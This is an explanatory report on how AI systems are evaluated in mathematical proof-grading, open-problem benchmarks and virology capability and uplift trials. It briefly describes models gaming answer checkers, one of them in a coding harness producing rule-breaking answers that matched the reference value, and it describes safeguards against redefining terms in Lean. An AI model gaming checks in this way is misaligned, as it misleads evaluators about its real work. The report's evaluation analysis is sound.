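*Pseudo-Formalization* also introduces FirstProofGradingBench, which tests whether a model finds the errors that First Proof's referees found in June. It uses the 16 proofs with an undisputed verdict, of which 13 are flawed and three are correct. GPT-5.5 read each proof with all its referee reports and listed each distinct error once, with the exact passage at fault and a description of the problem. This produced 24 labelled errors.

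In one of them, the proof had to show that a certain operation reverses containment between geometric objects called tropical linear spaces. It only states that the operation carries one relation to its reverse, "which is precisely the asserted reversal of containment". Although this is worded like a conclusion, the proof gives no argument for it.

The grader receives only the problem and the proof, and must list the errors it finds. For each error, it must quote a passage and explain what is wrong with it, so it gets no credit for flagging the right line for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 then checks which reported errors match the referees'.

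When GPT-5.5 graded the proofs directly, it found 54% of the errors the referees had listed. About 24% of the errors it reported were counted as false alarms because they weren't on the referees' list. Some could be real errors that the referees missed, so the true share of false alarms may be lower.

These figures are rough. Finding 54% of the 24 errors means finding about 13, so the 95% interval is roughly 35% to 72%. The test is also somewhat circular, because GPT-5.5 compiled the list, graded the proofs and matched the results, and its Pro version had probably written most of the proofs. The test included only three correct proofs, which is too few to estimate well how often a grader would reject a correct proof.

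### Restating a proof in pieces

*Pseudo-Formalization* proposes rewriting a proof as a series of small blocks before checking it. Each block is in ordinary language but states its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them, much as a formal proof in Lean does.

1. A model translates the proof into blocks. It can then compare them with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results it relies on are correct.
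3. A further call to the model sorts real errors from typos and harmless ambiguities.
4. The whole check can run several times. A proof passes only if no run finds an error.

A flawed solution to a 2024 IMO problem shows how this helps. The solution first proved that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. Later it assumed that all the nonzero numbers in *S* had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since 1 and −2 could both be in *S*. The grader caught this error, which is easy to miss in a long proof but much easier to see in a block that states the premise beside the claim.

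On FirstProofGradingBench, the block method found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% with repeated runs, while repeating direct grading found hardly any more. False alarms were about as common as before, at 23% in one run. The gain in a single run was about three errors, so this result alone is weak evidence that the method works.

The results on larger sets are more convincing. One set consists of 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The block method found more of these errors than direct grading and raised fewer false alarms, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs with the small model GPT-5.4 mini. On olympiad proofs, the same model found around 90% of the faulty steps with either method, so results on those proofs are a poor guide to performance on research papers.

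Another option is to set tasks that are easier to grade. MathArena gives models false statements to prove, so the grader only has to decide whether the response presents a proof, because any such proof must be wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the grader with a human on 100 of these responses. The two agreed on 95, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

### Which uses current graders are good enough for

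Strong models are good enough to check final answers against a correct answer key, and MathArena now relies on one to do this. They are also good enough to estimate a model's average score on olympiad proofs, if people check the marking schemes and review a sample of the marks. Close rankings and individual marks that matter need more care, because even ProofGrader was off by two or more points on about 22% of solutions.

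Graders can also help choose among several attempts at a problem. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points out of 7, close to the 4.62 average for the best proof of each problem. The picks of a grader that could only mark proofs "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, because it couldn't rank proofs with the same mark.

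A model grader is useful for a first check of research proofs but can't replace a referee. Suppose that half of a batch of 100 proofs are wrong, each with one serious error, and that a grader finds two-thirds of those errors and never flags a sound proof. It would pass the 50 sound proofs and about 17 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the proofs it passed would be wrong. A mathematician could save time by sending back the proofs with confirmed errors, but would have to read the rest as carefully as before.

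## Unsolved problems as a test of mathematical research

An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has solved. Open problems are attractive tests for AI because they have no answer key that could leak into a model's training data or contain a mistake. A correct solution is also new mathematics, whereas a solution to a First Proof problem only proves what a mathematician has already proved.

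In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Yet the best system scored 3% on the most carefully controlled benchmark of open problems. These results are compatible because even a low success rate produces hundreds of solutions when a company tries thousands of problems.

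### Tao's four objections

Most news about AI and open problems comes from companies announcing that they have solved one. As the mathematician Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), most of this evidence does not come from controlled conditions. It has four weaknesses:

- Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems and put the cost of each below $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.
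- Companies often keep the number of attempts and the computing cost to themselves.
- A skilled user may have steered the model, and readers can't tell how much.
- Some or all of the solution may already be in the literature. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature.

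Adamczewski and Bloom add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody systematically compares different models on the same open problems. An organiser can deal with most of these objections by choosing the problems in advance, giving every model the same budget and reporting every result. Overlap with earlier work is harder to rule out. An open problem has no complete published solution, but its proof may be a small variation on a known method, and experts can take some time to recognise this.

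### Answers that a program can check

An organiser without an answer key can still mark solutions by choosing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. FrontierMath Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, has 50 of these. One of its sample problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a table of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody has found one, but a short program could check a proposed table almost instantly.

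Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that each model gets four attempts at a problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. A solution counts towards the headline score only after a mathematician confirms it.

This format excludes most open problems, which require a proof of a general statement. It also gives no credit for showing that the desired object doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system might solve only 60%. The checking programs can also be faulty. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

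Epoch AI keeps its checkers private and sells access to them. HorizonMath, which Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, introduce, makes all of its checkers public. AI agents searched the research literature for candidate problems, and experts narrowed the list to 113. The problems come in three kinds:

- Some ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. The checker compares the formula with the reference value, usually to 20 digits.
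- Some ask for an improvement on a published record. For example, one asks for seven increasing rows of six whole numbers, each starting at 0, such that all the differences within rows are distinct. The largest number must be 111 or less, because the record is 112.
- Some ask for an object that nobody has found, such as three 10-by-10 Latin squares of which every pair fits together in a particular way.

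The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5%. Seven of those 13 were among the ten problems with known answers that Wang and colleagues included for calibration. The model solved 6 of the 103 unsolved problems, or about 6%.

One of the six was a complicated integral, approximately 1.77425, that came up in a physics-related calculation. The model found the formula

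Γ(1/4)² ÷ (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² ÷ √π

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation. But the problem was open only in the sense that the paper it came from gave no formula. "Unsolved" can describe a question that hardly anyone has tried as well as one that has defeated specialists for decades.

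Answers that match the reference value must also be checked for rule-breaking. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a coding harness, produced 50 matching answers that broke the rules, for instance by computing the number instead of finding a formula for it. HorizonMath uses an AI model to catch such answers, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can accept invalid answers and reject valid ones.

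### How FrontierMath Erdős works

FrontierMath Erdős avoids these difficulties by requiring a formal proof in Lean. Its problems come from a website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects questions that Erdős posed. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

Bloom had criticised using the whole site as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. For the new benchmark, Bloom picked 68 problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them, if found by a person, had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

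The choice is openly subjective and favours Bloom's own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so a single new idea about them could conceivably solve several problems. The 68 entries cover only 65 numbered problems. One of these is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate entry.

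The test runs as follows:

1. The model receives a conjecture written in Lean and tries to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still a fair task.
2. It works without human help or internet access. It has Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.
3. It gets one attempt, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.
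4. A program called Comparator checks the proof in a separate, sealed environment. It confirms that the proof is of exactly the right statement, uses only Lean's standard axioms and passes Lean's kernel.

Comparator also checks that the model has not changed any definitions. Otherwise, a model could redefine a term in the conjecture to make the statement trivially true.

### First results and repeated attempts

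GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

The 95% interval for Astra's score runs from about 1% to 10%, and a lead of two problems over the other models could easily be luck. But Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved the same two problems every time, so its original successes were probably not luck. It also solved three more problems.

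| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: the Erdős–Sós conjecture | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates in graph theory | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

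Astra disproved Problem 1 during the benchmark run. Epoch AI did not yet know the model's prices and recorded its costs at about half the true amount, so most attempts cost around $550. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding any solution that cost more than $300. With a limit of $550, the score would have been 3 out of 68, or 4%.

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five, leaving 63 unsolved.

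Problem 1 dates from 1931. In a set such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that if a set of *n* whole numbers has this property, its largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. It states that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, a tree being a connected graph without loops. When *k* is 3, the only tree is a path of two edges, and the conjecture just says that if there are more than *n*/2 edges, two of them must share a point. The general case had been open for more than sixty years, but Astra's proof is short.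 It counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the *n* points in some order, then pick a later point that has an edge to the first one. If the graph has *m* edges, there are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways to do this.
2. For any tree with *k* points, an argument by induction shows that the number of ways is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! plus a term that counts copies of the tree.
3. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, the extra term is zero. Then 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, so *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree.

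A specialist can follow this argument quickly, which makes it more useful than most AI proofs. Bloom considers the proof of Problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects it to take some time to understand.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October. Epoch AI lists these solutions separately from the benchmark scores. Many came from a single release by OpenAI.

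### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from across mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By their count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% had complete Lean proofs. These percentages imply the following rough counts.

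| | Problems | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Results published | 372 | 9% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proofs | about 156 | 4% |

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a lower figure for the share with formal proofs, about a third. OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs as they became available, so the two figures may be from different dates, or they may be based on different counting methods.

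The release answers some of Tao's objections. It reports how many problems were attempted, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate this at very roughly $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) relays the company's claim that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, which would leave little room for human steering.

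Outsiders can't test that claim because they don't have the model and so can't measure how often it would succeed again. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Outsiders can check the finished proofs, and at least one has rerun the Lean check on the most famous of them.

The proofs also contained errors. OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they say is normal in research mathematics. Together, these errors affect less than 5% of the 372 problems, but the count dates from four days after the release, when mathematicians had barely begun to read the proofs. Some results also depend on others in the release. A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions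 in fractions relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed at the time.

The most famous result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its nontrivial zeros all lie in a strip where a coordinate called the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin sliver. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably cost far more than the average. About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the full hypothesis.

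### How mathematicians reacted

In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says one proof, evidently the one about the zeta function, would earn a human an "instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments within days. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field. Roman Sauer found a favourite technique, which Sauer had used in a recent paper, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This shows how hard overlap is to judge, because the technique was known but nobody had thought to use it there.

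Others were worried or angry. Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls a lunch at which an older colleague, who had long been calm about AI's abilities, said "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the solved problems, expected checking them all to take months and found the quality of the write-ups wildly uneven. Wilton also objected that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates or explained how it chose the problems. The objection about selection is valid, but the one about failure rates is only partly fair, because OpenAI did publish statistics on the problems it attempted.

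### What a formal proof settles

In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages, which is a lot to check. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal proof verified the result in November 2026. A formal proof settles whether a conclusion follows from the axioms. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee to Lean.

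Even with a formal proof, experts must check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. This can be difficult even before anyone writes any Lean, because Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each ambiguous problem.

Problem 741, for example, is about the density of a set, the long-run share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians use an upper density and a lower density, the highest and lowest values it keeps approaching. An AI agent in an earlier project disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density. The version with lower density is still open. Lean accepted both proofs, but a person had to decide whether they answered Erdős's question.

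For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each one. Leech and colleagues report that nobody had made such a check for OpenAI's October release. The risk of error is low for the zeta-function result, because its statement is only nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the function, but much higher for a conjecture that needs pages of new definitions.

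Lean also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. It would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it would accept a proof of a forgotten puzzle.

People may still be unable to learn from a proof that Lean accepts. Tao describes five stages that a result goes through: someone finds a proof, verifies it, and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and finally it becomes part of the standard theory. AI has mainly accelerated the first two. Human authors often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs tend to make hard and easy steps look alike. Tao suggests that authors should not publish even a computer-verified result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

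That standard would exclude many correct theorems, but it makes sense if the purpose of research is understanding. Bloom's work on Problem 1 shows what the later stages involve. Astra's proof used matrices, and while trying to understand it, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural.

### Binder's count of major problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) examines how many important problems AI had solved. This required a measure of importance that no AI company had chosen, so Binder, with help from Claude Fable, ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature.

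In the six months or so to 2 December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100 problems, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Average share resolved per year | Resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 |
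| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 |

The total since May across the top 300 is 95, nearly a third. Reaching that total at the historical rate would have taken more than 25 years.

Among the top 300 problems, about one AI result in five is an explicit counterexample, compared with about one in four human results over the previous decade. These figures, from Binder, do not support some mathematicians' earlier suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

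Counting mentions is a crude way to measure importance. It favours old problems with memorable names and can miss a question that matters greatly to a small field. Some of the 32 proofs may also turn out to be wrong, but even if ten did, the remaining 22 would be more than five times the old annual record. The ranking largely avoids the problem of unreported failures, because the 68 unsolved problems in the top 100 stay in the count whether or not a company tried them, but it doesn't record how many attempts each solution took.

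### How 3% and hundreds of solutions fit together

The simplest explanation is the number of problems tried. If Astra kept its 3% success rate on 4,000 problems of the same difficulty, it would solve about 120. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, which is within the margin of error for Astra's score.

FrontierMath Erdős also requires the model to do more within its $300 budget, because it has to both solve the problem and write the proof in Lean. Writing the proof in Lean often costs more than solving the problem. Binder estimates an average of $110 to solve a problem, based on nine cases, and $940 to formalise a solution, based on 49. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that formalising a proof would cost, on average, about three times the $300 budget.

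The unit distance problem, an Erdős problem about points in the plane, is an extreme case. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls OpenAI's May 2026 solution the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof was 18 pages long, but its Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. A model that found such a proof during the benchmark would probably run out of money before it could submit the proof.

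AI is quickly getting better at formalising proofs. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Scores on FrontierMath Erdős could therefore rise even if models became no better at finding proofs.

OpenAI also used a newer, unreleased model, which was probably stronger than the version of Astra that Epoch AI tested. Companies can spend far more on a problem they care about. Binder estimates that the Navier–Stokes solution used $2.7 million of computing, or 9,000 times the benchmark's limit.

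The difficulty of Bloom's problems may explain less of the gap than expected. By late October, a quarter of them had been solved, and Binder found that AI solved famous problems at least as often as less famous ones.

For a mathematician with one particular problem, the success rate matters more than the total number of problems solved. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, which is modest for an important theorem. But that is an average over many problems, and someone who keeps paying for attempts at a single one may get nothing. Epoch AI had Astra try 56 of the problems two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and it solved none of them.

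## A virology test that models passed and a laboratory trial with novices

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Since early 2026, the best AI models have outscored every virologist who took the test. In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help beginners do real laboratory work. About 5% of the beginners with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it.

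Together, the test and the trial are one of the few direct checks on whether a high benchmark score predicts practical help. Their results may be consistent despite appearing to conflict, because the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit and tested a different mix of skills on a different kind of person.

AI companies and governments care about the answer because virology is "dual-use": the same skills can serve vaccine research or help someone do harm.

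### Questions about failed experiments

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, published the test in April 2025. The test is meant to measure tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and from colleagues but rarely write down. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the questions came about:

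1. 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research behind them, and the average was nearly six years.
2. Other experts reviewed and edited each question. Writers and reviewers did not know one another's names.
3. People without expertise tried to answer the questions with web search, and SecureBio removed those they could answer.

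This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology, along with a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous.

Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must identify all the true ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Any mistake results in a score of zero for the question.

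Test-takers get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly, so their scores are lower than the share of statements they get right. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, their chance of getting the whole question right is *q*⁵. Someone who judges 80% of the statements correctly would then score only 33%, and someone who guesses would score 3%.

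### Scores of virologists and models

For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the specialities they had named. This is a tougher comparison for the models than random questions would be. The virologists still averaged only 22.1%.

The 2026 scores in the table come from SecureBio's pre-release testing reports on GPT-5.5 (SecureBio, 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The last column comes from applying the five-statement formula in reverse, so it is only a rough guide.

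| | Score | Share of experts outperformed | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | – | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 82% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 54% | 100% | 88% |

OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. By this estimate, it judged 85% of the statements correctly, compared with 74% for the virologists, which is still a clear lead but a smaller one. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test.

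SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, based on at least ten runs. A margin this narrow can only reflect variation between runs. It leaves out sampling error, which is about 5 points either way for 322 questions.

The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, so the virologists' low score means that an expert working alone often disagrees with the consensus of other experts. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have absorbed scattered advice from hundreds of specialists and are good at guessing what a group of them would say. Laboratories also do things differently, so some answers in the key may reflect one group's habits rather than the only correct approach.

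SecureBio noticed a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the answer key. As with Humanity's Last Exam, errors in the key matter more as scores rise. GPT-5.6 Sol still gets 46% of the questions wrong by the official key, and it would be hard to find out how many of those answers the key wrongly marks as incorrect. Virologists match the key less than a quarter of the time, so asking a single virologist wouldn't be enough.

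### Other biology benchmarks

In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on several benchmarks, with ten runs of each. The top score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and models matched or exceeded experts on several of the other benchmarks.

Epoch AI later combined Justen's data with figures from other papers and from AI companies' own reports. In early 2023, models were below the expert baseline on most of the multiple-choice tests that companies use to assess biological risk. They have since passed it and come close to a perfect score on most of these tests, so VCT was one of the few that could still distinguish between strong models. But the human baselines come from several studies, and "expert level" does not mean the same thing on every test.

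### Whether the expert baseline was fair

Zhang and colleagues report that experts taking VCT and two related tests had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. That is a reasonable amount of time to read a few papers.

The ban on consulting colleagues is a bigger limitation. According to SecureBio's post, virologists who get stuck show their images and notes to several colleagues, and the test simulates this experience. But the baseline measures how well virologists do alone. A model that beats it might still do no better than a ten-minute conversation with a colleague.

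Low motivation could also have reduced the experts' scores. All-or-nothing marking rewards people who check every statement, and an expert with little to gain may stop at an answer that looks about right. SecureBio's post doesn't say how much the experts earned or whether they were paid more for correct answers.

The post doesn't give the number of experts either. The percentiles of 75, 81 and 94 would fit a panel of 16, in which o3 beat all but one expert, or a panel of 36, in which it beat all but two. Other sizes are possible, but if the panel was this small, "94% of virologists" is a rough figure.

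Each expert also answered only some of the questions, so individual scores are noisy. On another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. The noise probably makes it harder for a model to beat every expert than if they had all taken the full test, because a few experts will score well by luck on a short set of questions.

None of these problems is likely to account for the whole gap. Virologists with more time, better pay and a colleague to consult would surely score higher than 22%, and they might well have beaten the models of 2024. But they would need to more than double their score to match the models of 2026.

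### Novices with AI at a computer

A model that answers experts' questions well can still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested this by giving biology benchmarks to novices. For the written tests, they recruited ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. The participants alternated between tasks where they could use several leading AI models and tasks where they had only the internet.

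On VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for the experts. They also scored higher than the experts on a similar test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on a test of general molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%).

The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks, including programming tasks that 47 other participants did. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The share of right answers rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

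SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer with web search from VCT, so novices with web search were bound to do badly on the rest. This inflates the gap on that test. Ten people is also a very small sample, even if each answers many questions.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, a model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' 25.3%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and they may have rejected good advice they couldn't judge.

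The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But the team stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found its questions online. Access to the questions may explain some of the novices' lead.

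### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these tests take place on a screen. In early 2025, o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they couldn't do otherwise. A co-author of Active Site's trial explains this gap in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

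*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which had 153 participants. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biology-related subjects, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques.

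An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group, so that the training would not favour either group.

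The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were practising with pipettes as a warm-up and measuring RNA. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, so participants had to find a method and choose their own materials. They could try as often as they liked.

The trial was more rigorous than most evaluations of AI. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial started and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know whether AI had helped to produce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the funding and gave input on some aspects of the design, but had no authority over it or over the running of the trial.

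### What the trial found

The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The table combines the figures of Hong and colleagues with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
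| Core: keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as those without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be from under 2% to about 17%. Two more successes would have given the AI group a higher success rate than the group without AI.

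The clearest sign of a benefit was in keeping cells alive, where the AI group succeeded more often, in fewer attempts and about six days sooner. If AI made no difference to success on this task, a gap this large in its favour would still appear about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues compared four tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and if AI made no difference on any of them, the chance that at least one would show such a gap is about one in five. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and statistically significant. But that analysis excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and they may have differed between the groups.

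The AI group also got further into the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a few extra people who get started can put the AI group ahead at every later step.

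The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. With it, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the range includes no benefit, and the researchers chose this method only after seeing how few people had finished.

### Too few successes to measure

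The simplest explanation for the disappointing main result is that the trial was too small for such hard tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results came in, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

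| Median forecast | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 17 virology experts | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The trial shows that the forecasts for the AI group were too high. Four of the group's 77 novices succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' 16% is above that. The forecasts could still be right about the relative benefit, because the forecast ratio of 2.3 is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. People who cite the trial as proof that AI gave novices no help are therefore claiming too much.

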